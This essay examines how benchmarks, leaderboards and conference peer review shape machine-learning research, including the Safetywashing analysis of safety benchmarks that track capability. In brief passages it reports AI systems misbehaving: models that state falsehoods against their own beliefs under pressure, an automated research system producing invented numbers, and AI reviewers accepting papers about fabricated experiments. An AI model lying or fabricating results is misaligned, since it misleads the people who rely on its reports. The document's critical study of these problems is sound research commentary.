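Benchmarks also let outsiders compete. A student with no connection to a famous laboratory can download the data, and other researchers will find a better score hard to dismiss. The statistician David Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition "frictionless reproducibility", and Lotfi and colleagues accept that it speeds up research. But Diaz-Rodriguez argues that rewards for reaching the state of the art favour results that take more computing power and data than small groups can afford.

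### Lucky winners

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a method's true accuracy is 80%. Its measured score will vary with the items that happen to be in the test set, and the typical size of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Suppose we test 20 equally good methods, each with a true score of 80%, on a fresh sample of 1,000 items per method. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 82.4% and look 2.4 points better than it is. This can happen without any cheating, either when one team tries 20 versions and reports the best or when 20 teams try one version each and only the winner publishes. The effect is larger on small benchmarks. With 400 harmful requests instead of 1,000 items, the winner would look 3.7 points better than it is.

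A shared test set makes the effect smaller, because a set that happens to contain many easy items raises every method's score. The scores of equally good methods can differ only because of items that some methods get right and others get wrong. Two unrelated methods with 80% accuracy would differ in this way on 32% of the items. If the methods are closely related and differ on only 8%, the winner's expected advantage falls from 2.4 points to 1.2.

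Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found this overlap in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they repeatedly split the contest's final test data in two, the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose or fell together, because the entries failed on roughly the same items. Comparing entries item by item is therefore much more sensitive than comparing their averages. Even so, with 8,400 test items and a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the top entry.

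### Using the same test set again and again

The best-of-20 calculation assumes that nobody sees a score before designing the next method. Under that assumption, a test set can survive a great deal of use. If k methods are all fixed in advance and the test set has n items, the chance that at least one measured error rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 items, this bound puts a single method's score within 1.4 points of its true value with 95% probability. The margin grows to 2.3 points if it must hold for 1,000 methods at once, and to 3.0 for a million.

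The bound no longer applies once people use earlier scores to design later methods. Blum and Hardt show how badly it can fail with a deliberate attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits k sets of random answers to the n test items, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance would predict, and the vote combines these small advantages. The measured accuracy rises above 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the task. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions on 4,000 items would produce a combined score of about 57%, whereas picking the highest-scoring submission would give only about 52%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, accuracy on another 8,000 items not used in the attack stayed close to 50%.

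Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best, so participants learn nothing from small fluctuations. If the margin is one percentage point, a participant can get at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit. Blum and Hardt prove that the worst-case error under this mechanism grows with (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises that quantity by about a quarter, while √(k/n) grows about 32-fold.

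They also ran 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. This suggests that the protection does little to distort rankings, but they could not tell from this contest how much it helps, because little overfitting had occurred there. The mechanism is also weaker if people can enter under several names, because the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

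Most academic benchmarks have no such gatekeeper. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers often have full access to the test set and copy code and settings from earlier winners. A new method can therefore build on thousands of earlier looks at the test data, even if its developers look only once. Blum and Hardt explain why this may do less harm than the theory allows. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new method beats the previous best by a clear margin is, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

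### ImageNet rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same benchmark, the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of this reuse in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same photo-sharing site, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, and ran old and new models on the original and new test sets.

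Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the drop was equal to roughly five years of progress.

The ranking hardly changed, however. On ImageNet, the top model slipped to third place, the fourth moved up to first with almost the same score, and AlexNet, the model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, stayed in 64th. Models 10 points apart on the old images were about 11 points apart on the new ones for ImageNet and about 17 for CIFAR-10. If reuse had caused the losses, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from, but these models lost less than the older ones.

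Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded the share of workers who agreed that each image showed the named object, and they built two more test sets from images with higher agreement. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set for the images that workers agreed on most, and 12 points lower for the set that best matched the original's level of agreement. All of these images were correctly labeled, but filtering them differently changed average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet models tested.

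This is good evidence against the worst fear about reuse, but it doesn't show that reuse is harmless. Recht and colleagues note that reuse could have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle contests that found no significant overfitting in classification, and other work suggesting that having many classes makes overfitting harder. ImageNet has a thousand classes, whereas a test of whether a model refuses a harmful request may have only two outcomes. Arora and Zhang, whom Dehghani and colleagues also cite, warn that rebuilding a test set is difficult for rare or one-time events, which include some of the harms that safety researchers care about.

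### Which tasks go into the benchmark

Many benchmarks combine several tasks into one score, and the choice of tasks can change which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues studied this on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using results from about 55 models. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and the order of the top three differed among almost 60 of the selections.

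The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. When 32 models were compared on 19 image tasks, a different model came first on each of the natural, specialist and structured groups of images. In a test of how well 11 models handle long inputs, leaving out one kind of task changed which model came first. Some of this is probably noise, since strong models with similar scores swap places easily, and counting different rankings can't separate noise from real differences between tasks. Either way, a claim to be "state of the art" can depend on a choice that a new method's developers did not make and may not mention. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) studies how to make this choice, looking for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking from a larger pool.

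Reviewers help keep researchers on the same benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues say reviewers commonly complain that a method "was not evaluated on X" or does not reach the state of the art on Z, and that authors respond by picking safe benchmarks. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one had used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve matching two or more pieces of text, which suits some model designs better than others. They suggest that the field might have put more work into other designs if GLUE had used equally plausible tasks of another kind.

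In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, communities working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and that much of the field relied on datasets from a small number of elite institutions. Some concentration is necessary, because groups can't compare results unless they use the same benchmark. But a flaw in a popular dataset can affect hundreds of papers. For example, in a standard test of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, models could often infer the right label from only one of the two sentences, so a high score was poor evidence that they understood how the sentences were related. The test lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

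Lotfi and colleagues think this problem is more serious for safety. People have to decide what counts as safe or aligned before anyone can score it, whereas whether a picture shows a dog is a matter of fact. They argue that benchmark scores tracked real progress in general ability, but that nobody has yet shown the same is true for safety. They also quote Recht's comment that machine-learning practice "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", which it isn't for a safety problem with no agreed score.

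New approaches are also at a disadvantage because established methods have had years of tuning on the popular benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of neural machine translation, which existed in the 1990s but became competitive only after hardware, data and training methods improved. But the early systems may simply not have been good yet. Reviewers can also make exceptions, as another of their examples shows. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other to produce realistic images, did not claim to outperform existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but NeurIPS accepted it, and it became one of the most cited in the field.

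### Unequal access

A researcher who can test more often has more chances of a lucky result. There has been a dispute about this at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Its users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a handful of companies knew they could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best one. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes against the lower-rated model.

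The platform's operators disputed the study. They replied that any company may submit more models, and that a company isn't treated unfairly because a rival submits more. The reply has some merit, since the 20 versions may differ in quality, and the best one's higher score may then reflect a better model as well as luck. But a right to submit more models is of little use to a competitor that didn't know about private testing. The leaderboard's ranking method doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) reports that in October 2024 a model's default rank was one plus the number of models that were statistically better. This stops readers from making too much of a tiny gap, but it doesn't account for how many unpublished versions a company tested.

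Academics face the same inequality, but it is harder to see. If one group can afford 200 training runs and another can afford five, the first reports the best of its 200. A reader who sees only the final scores can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

### When to trust a ranking but not a score

In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, asks why benchmarks have worked as well as they have. In an article about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks. He answers that their rankings carry over to new data far better than their scores do, so other researchers should rely on the rankings.

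Recht's experiment supports this, and *ImageNot* (2024) goes further by introducing a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, made from noisy material collected from the web. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Stable rankings are only partly reassuring for safety. A researcher can use a ranking to choose between two defences, but someone deciding whether to release a system needs a score that shows how often the better defence fails. A stable ranking may also order models by the wrong property, for instance if a safety score mainly reflects general capability.

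Hardt also warns that rankings have become less reliable for language models. In the ImageNet era, competitors trained on the same data. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what each was trained on, so a weaker model can rank higher because its training data was more like the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but in safety research the extra training could change the behaviour under study.

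Benchmarks with many tasks have another weakness. In an invented example, a benchmark orders models A and B by their average rank on three tasks. Then two weaker models, C and D, join.

| Model | Ranks with A and B only | Average | Ranks with all four | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
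| D | – | – | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |

B overtakes A, although neither model has changed and neither of the added models is competitive. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but would give more weight to tasks with a wide spread of scores. Drawing on voting theory, Hardt says that there is no perfect way to combine tasks, and that more varied tasks make a ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this one.

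One response to worn-out benchmarks is to keep adding items that current models get wrong. The institute's page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarises work from Hardt's group proving that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds. Another response, used when human graders can no longer keep up, is to have one language model grade the others. Model graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and statistical methods use a small number of human labels to correct this bias. But Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

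## Deadlines, rising submissions and short projects

Conferences, like benchmarks that rely on human graders, are short of human judgement. Papers arrive in large batches a few times a year, and their number is growing faster than the number of experienced reviewers.

### How fast submissions are growing

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML and ICLR grew even faster in their latest rounds.

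| Conference | Previous year | Latest year | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS (main track) | 15,671 (2024) | 21,575 (2025) | 38% |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |

The 2024 figure comes from NeurIPS (2024). People also quote 17,491 for that year, which adds 1,820 papers on datasets and benchmarks. The ICLR figures are from ICLR (2026) and the latest ICML figure is from ICML (2026). The ICML 2025 figure is from an official email posted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025). That count leaves out papers the organisers rejected without review, so if the 2026 count includes them, ICML grew a little less than the table suggests.

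Ben Recht, who led the rebuilding of ImageNet's test set, gives a higher figure for ICML 2026, over 33,000 submissions, in his blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). A list of ICML papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, has submission numbers up to about 34,800, so the higher figure probably includes entries that authors opened on the submission site and never completed. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions, based on the official count.

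Specialist conferences are growing too, but more slowly. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, had 16,092 submissions in 2026, up 24%, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). FAccT (2026), a much smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, had 985, up 21%.

The number of reviewers has kept up with submissions better at NeurIPS than at ICLR. NeurIPS had 0.87 reviewers per main-track paper in 2024 and 0.95 in 2025, while the ratio at ICLR fell from 1.58 in 2025 to 1.11 in 2026. But the NeurIPS chairs say that growth makes reviewing noisier, and that they had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the role.

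### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has measured this noise twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. If they had chosen papers at random at that year's acceptance rate of 22.5%, they would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

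In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers and found that review scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. This suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported a larger repeat of the experiment, run in 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and rerunning the process would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. Submissions had grown roughly fivefold since 2014, but decisions had not become noticeably less consistent. NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since 2021, and the chairs now describe new sources of noise. For example, some reviewers raised their scores only to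 end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion.

The NeurIPS committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, so if ICML's committees are about as consistent, Recht overstates the case when he calls ICML's accepted papers "a random subset". The NeurIPS committees still disagreed often enough to make resubmitting a rejected paper worthwhile.

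### How noise rewards volume

If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it is in after three submissions is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

Assuming that attempts are independent makes this estimate too optimistic for a typical paper, because rejected papers are weaker on average. The figures above imply that a paper rejected by one committee in the 2014 experiment had about a 17% chance of acceptance by the other. With a 25% chance on the first attempt and 17% on each of the next two, 48% of papers would be accepted within three attempts. Authors can also improve a paper between attempts, which would raise the figure.

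Noise in peer review helps authors who write many papers more than those who write a few good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight months of work can produce either one strong paper with a 50% chance of acceptance or four weak ones with a 15% chance each. The four weak papers would yield 0.6 acceptances on average, compared with 0.5 for the strong one.

| | One strong paper | Four weak papers |
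| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected acceptances with perfect reviewers | 1 | 0 |
| With noisy reviewers, one attempt each | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| With noisy reviewers, up to three attempts each | 0.88 | 1.54 |

These reviewers accept strong papers more than three times as often as weak ones. The weak papers together still get more acceptances than the strong one, and resubmission widens the gap because the strong paper has less to gain from another try. Being stricter may not help, since Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

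Resubmission also creates much of the work that reviewers complain about. If every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance and authors give up after three rejections, each paper is submitted 2.3 times on average. In a field of constant size, more than half of the papers under review would have been rejected before. Adding up the submissions to all three conferences would count many papers more than once.

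Some authors withdraw their papers rather than wait for a rejection. ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 of its 19,525 submissions. The acceptance rate was 27.4% across all submissions, including withdrawn ones, and 39% among the 13,763 that stayed until a decision. An author who withdraws after poor reviews can send the paper to the next conference sooner.

### The argument against deadlines

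Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who was on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board, made the best-known case against this system in early 2020, in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*. He wrote that his group went from one deadline to the next roughly every two months, and that students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time. These students started with a date and looked for a question small enough to fit it, which reverses the usual order of research.

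He argued that the rush leaves too little time to check results, so papers may contain errors or add very little. Authors then tend to move on to the next paper instead of fixing the last one. He thought a journal model with no fixed deadline would give authors a reason to keep improving a paper until it was ready. He also attributed the volume of submissions partly to noise in reviewing, since a rejected paper gets new reviewers at the next conference and eventually gets in.

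Bengio estimated that doctoral students now produce at least 50% more papers during their degrees than students did 20 or 30 years earlier, and he believed that some of the most important advances came from slower work. Both were impressions from long experience, and he offered no measurements. He may be right about slower work, but people remember the slow projects that succeeded more easily than those that produced nothing.

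In their 2025 position paper on the conference model, Chen and colleagues report that the average author's output more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. If each co-author gets full credit for a paper, though, this figure also rises when author lists get longer, even if nobody spends less time on each project. They also classed 71% of the online discussions they analysed about the conferences as negative, but this is weak evidence about researchers in general because people with complaints are more likely to post. Their warning about crowded venues looks stronger since ICML 2026, which sold out for the first time, with 20,456 people attending in person.

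The ICML 2026 chairs introduced rules against "thinly sliced contributions", in which an author submits many papers with small variations on one theme (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). They did not say how common the practice was.

Frequent deadlines might even reduce the rush. If there were only one conference a year, missing its deadline would delay a paper by a year, so authors would be strongly tempted to submit unfinished work. When another deadline is two months away, they lose much less time by waiting. Whether they do wait depends on how many papers they need, so changing the calendar alone might achieve little if hiring committees went on counting papers.

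### Evidence from biology

Economists have studied rushed work and short time horizons in other sciences, where they can compare similar researchers under different pressures. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could judge quality without citations or reviewers' opinions.

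Hill and Stein estimated each protein's likely importance from what was known about it beforehand. More important proteins attracted more competition, and researchers finished those proteins' structures faster and at lower quality. Important proteins might also be harder to work with, which would lower quality too, so they looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among these scientists, as we would expect if racing was the cause.

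The mechanism could easily apply to safety research, where many groups start on the same problem when a new kind of model appears. If it does, the most important problems would get the most hurried work. But a race creates a different pressure from a deadline, because a racing biologist doesn't know when a rival will finish, whereas everyone submitting to NeurIPS has the same date. The conference also doesn't penalize authors for a rival's very recent preprint. We can't apply the biology estimate of the effect's size to safety papers either, because they have no equivalent of the database's quality measures.

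*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished researchers on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. HHMI tolerates early failure and judges people over longer periods, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and expected specified results. The HHMI researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their work moved towards new topics. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

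HHMI did not choose its researchers at random. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for differences in past performance, but the institute may have spotted promise that earlier records didn't show. Its support also brings freedom, money and prestige, so the results can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone. The researchers were also established scientists with their own laboratories. A doctoral student given five years without deadlines might use the time less well or be unable to find a job afterwards. The study is better evidence for changing how funders support senior safety researchers than for abolishing conference deadlines.

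### Cheap papers and cheap reviews

Language models have made both papers and reviews easier to write. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had screened the papers and reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. Pangram classed about 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, but only about 1% of the papers. The company has an interest in finding a lot of AI text, and all detectors make errors, but these problems less easily explain the gap between the two figures. The gap makes sense because authors put their names on papers and want them to succeed, while reviewers are anonymous and get little for their work.

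ICML 2026 found more direct evidence of reviewers using language models. The organisers assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, one of which banned language models, and put hidden marks in the papers to catch reviewers who uploaded them to a model anyway. According to Recht, they flagged about 800 reviews, checked each by hand, and rejected about 500 papers that the offending reviewers had submitted. Reviewers could have avoided detection by copying out the text or removing the marks, so 800 is a minimum.

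The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track required papers to be substantially human-written. NeurIPS (2026) reports that its chairs asked for evidence that people had done the work on 123 submissions (12.7%), which does not establish that they broke the rule. The share is much higher than Pangram's 1%, but the two are hard to compare because position papers need no experiments and are easier to generate.

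AI assistance is fine if the research is sound, but a polished paper no longer shows that someone spent months on it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of the AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, in which five of twelve experiments failed because of coding errors and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes, so these rates are a poor guide to current tools. They also cite a 2026 study in which an auditor looking for hidden flaws in AI-produced research was right 53.7% of the time with only the paper, which is usually all that conference reviewers have, and 81.5% of the time with records of how the work was done.

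Automated reviewers don't solve this. In an adversarial test, also cited by Liu and colleagues, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and some AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of them. A few of the AI reviews raised integrity concerns but still gave a score high enough for acceptance.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* presents a model but no new data. In the model, aiming for acceptance is more rewarding than exploratory work when the share of hurried reviews exceeds −a/b. Making papers easier to write can lower this threshold, because a includes the difference in effort between the two kinds of work. With invented values of a = −0.3 and b = 0.5, exploratory work is more rewarding until 60% of reviews are hurried. If AI tools reduce the effort needed for acceptance-oriented papers by 0.1, a becomes −0.2 and the threshold falls to 40%. If they reduce it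 by 0.3, exploratory work loses its advantage even when every reviewer is careful.

The result depends on AI reducing the effort needed for one kind of work more than for the other. If it reduced the effort of exploratory research by the same amount, the threshold would not move. Liu and colleagues allow for this, and for the possibility that more reviewers or easier checking could keep reviews from becoming more hurried as submissions rise. Nobody has yet measured the quantities needed to tell which way a real conference is moving.

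### Safety work that takes longer

Some safety questions can't be answered in a few months. To find out whether a laboratory test predicts harm in use, researchers have to wait until people have used the system and enough incidents have been collected to compare with the test scores. A study of whether long-term use of a chatbot makes people more dependent on it needs ethical approval, volunteers and months of follow-up. A team testing whether auditors can find a hidden flaw in a model may have to train the model, hide the flaw and recruit the auditors before it gets any results. Theoretical work on what it would mean for a system to be honest has no predictable end date.

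Researchers can sometimes divide such projects into smaller papers, for example by publishing the design of a study before its results. This works best when the parts are useful on their own. Results from the first half of a year-long follow-up may be misleading if the harm appears later.

Slow work also has a drawback particular to this field. Companies may replace a model before a year-long study of it is finished, and the results may not apply to its successor. A researcher who finds a way round the safeguards of a widely used model should report it quickly, while people still use the model and its developer can fix the problem. A method for checking whether safety tests are valid should stay useful for longer, so delay matters less.

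The main reason to defend deadlines is that they make people stop polishing, get co-authors to work on the same thing at the same time, and bring results to others who can use or correct them. A student who publishes a small result early may learn in the first year, rather than the fourth, that an approach is flawed. Bengio accepts that conferences once sped up research in this way, but thinks preprints now do it better. Preprints are better for sharing results, since anyone can post one on any day, but they don't give researchers a reason to finish, and researchers who set their own deadlines can keep moving them.

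The defence of conference deadlines is weaker for a year-long study, because the researchers already have a date when the last follow-up is due. They can submit to whichever conference comes next, so missing one deadline does them little harm. However, they have no paper to show while the study is running.

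## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A safety researcher who can't wait for a long study to finish may try to beat the best score on an existing safety benchmark. But if more capable models score higher on that benchmark even when nobody has worked on their safety, a new record may reflect little more than a bigger model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often safety scores track general capability. It appeared online in July and at NeurIPS later that year. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 safety roadmap, came up with the idea for the paper and decided how to frame it.

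### From a table of scores to a correlation

The study covers 26 chat models that anyone can download, the newest from spring 2024. Ren and colleagues collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which test general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and similar abilities. They then rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models.

They then computed the table's first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 columns on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is

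w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

where B₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. It runs from −7.56 for the smallest model to 4.85 for the most capable.

Finally, they compared the capability score with each safety benchmark, after flipping safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

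1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80% in the paper's notation. Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation.

They treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A closer comparison is their correlation with the capability score, which averages 83% across the 12 benchmarks and is lowest, at 61.5%, for a mathematics test. These figures are slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score.

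### Results by area

| Area | Benchmark | What raises the score | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | MT-Bench | Answers that a grader model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Oversight | QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
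| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Robustness | ANLI | Solving inference questions that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
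| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | Getting hazardous biology questions wrong | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The computing power used to train a model predicted many of the same scores about as well, with a correlation of 79.8% for MT-Bench.

A safety benchmark's topic is a poor guide to how its scores correlate with general capability. The two ethics benchmarks in the table show opposite results, and so do the two robustness benchmarks. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of a model's knowledge of ethics may track capability more than tests of its behavior, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

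How closely a calibration measure tracks general capability can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with model accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. In the simplest case, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This second term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. For example, a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time and a model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model wrongly appears better calibrated.

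Ren and colleagues chose which benchmarks to include, so "around half" is not an estimate for safety benchmarks in general. Several of the high correlations come from tests that few people would call safety tests if they saw only the questions. QuALITY is a reading test, and GPQA (77.7%) is a set of graduate-level science questions. The study includes both because researchers use them in work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose output people can't fully check. These details are lost when a literature review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), lists GPQA among "widely used safety benchmarks" that correlate with capability.

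### How to read a negative correlation

Since a higher score always means a safer model, a negative correlation means the more capable models looked less safe. On the sycophancy test, for example, they were more likely to give the answer the user seemed to want. A developer can't raise a score like this just by training a larger model, so an improvement probably took deliberate work.

A benchmark with a strong negative correlation is still closely tied to capability. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and the safety score is the share of questions a model gets wrong. The correlation of −87.5% between this score and capability therefore mostly reflects that more capable models know more biology. A model can score well by knowing little, so a paper that reports a better WMDP score also needs to show that the model still performs well on harmless tasks.

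Weak models can look safe on tests of behaviour too. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between safety scores and general capability was −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. Base models have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The difference may arise because they have not learned to refuse, so the weaker ones look safe when they fail to produce anything harmful.

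### What a paper can claim

Suppose an older model scores 50 on a truthfulness benchmark and a larger, newer one scores 60. A team has a training method that adds 2 points to either model. If the team applies the method to the newer model and compares the result with the published record of 50, it can accurately report a gain of 12 points, even though 10 of them come from switching models. This gain meets a reviewer's demand for a state-of-the-art result, but it greatly overstates what the method does for safety.

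Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as an advance in safety. They think it happens because companies want good publicity, researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. As an example from industry, they cite Google DeepMind, which has reported scores on the unambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety metric. BBQ includes those questions as a foil for its ambiguous ones, and scores on them correlate with capability at 76.8%. Ren and colleagues show that researchers have the opportunity to make claims like this, but they did not count how many papers do.

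The obvious safeguard is to compare methods on the same model. In the example, both rows of the results table would use the newer model, and the gain would be 2 points however strongly the benchmark correlates with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early work on whether image classifiers can handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later papers dropped those metrics. Ren and colleagues concede that comparing methods on one model is still common in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer can ask for a same-model comparison in one sentence, and it is more informative than the correlation for judging a particular method.

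The correlation is more useful for choosing a problem. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the paper, argues that safety researchers should leave highly correlated problems to people working on capabilities, because those problems will shrink as models improve. Publication incentives push the other way, since researchers can regularly report record scores on a benchmark where each new model does better. A student who chooses a less correlated problem may have nothing to report.

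### Where the argument is weak

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because the correlation reflects only how models rank, not how often they fail. The correlation may also have a cause other than capability. A reader of the post pointed out that the most capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive even if its questions stayed the same. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

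A benchmark is also an imperfect measure of the property it stands for. If TruthfulQA scores improve with scale, honesty may be improving too, or TruthfulQA may be a poor test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) supports the second explanation. It tests whether a model's statements under pressure to lie match its beliefs, and separately whether those beliefs are accurate. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% between computing power and honesty. Rising TruthfulQA scores were therefore not a good reason to stop researching honesty.

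A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. They recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the capabilities correlation and aim for a low one, but a small, noisy test could meet that standard by accident. The reader of the post also noted that developers could lower the correlation by choosing models with more safety training.

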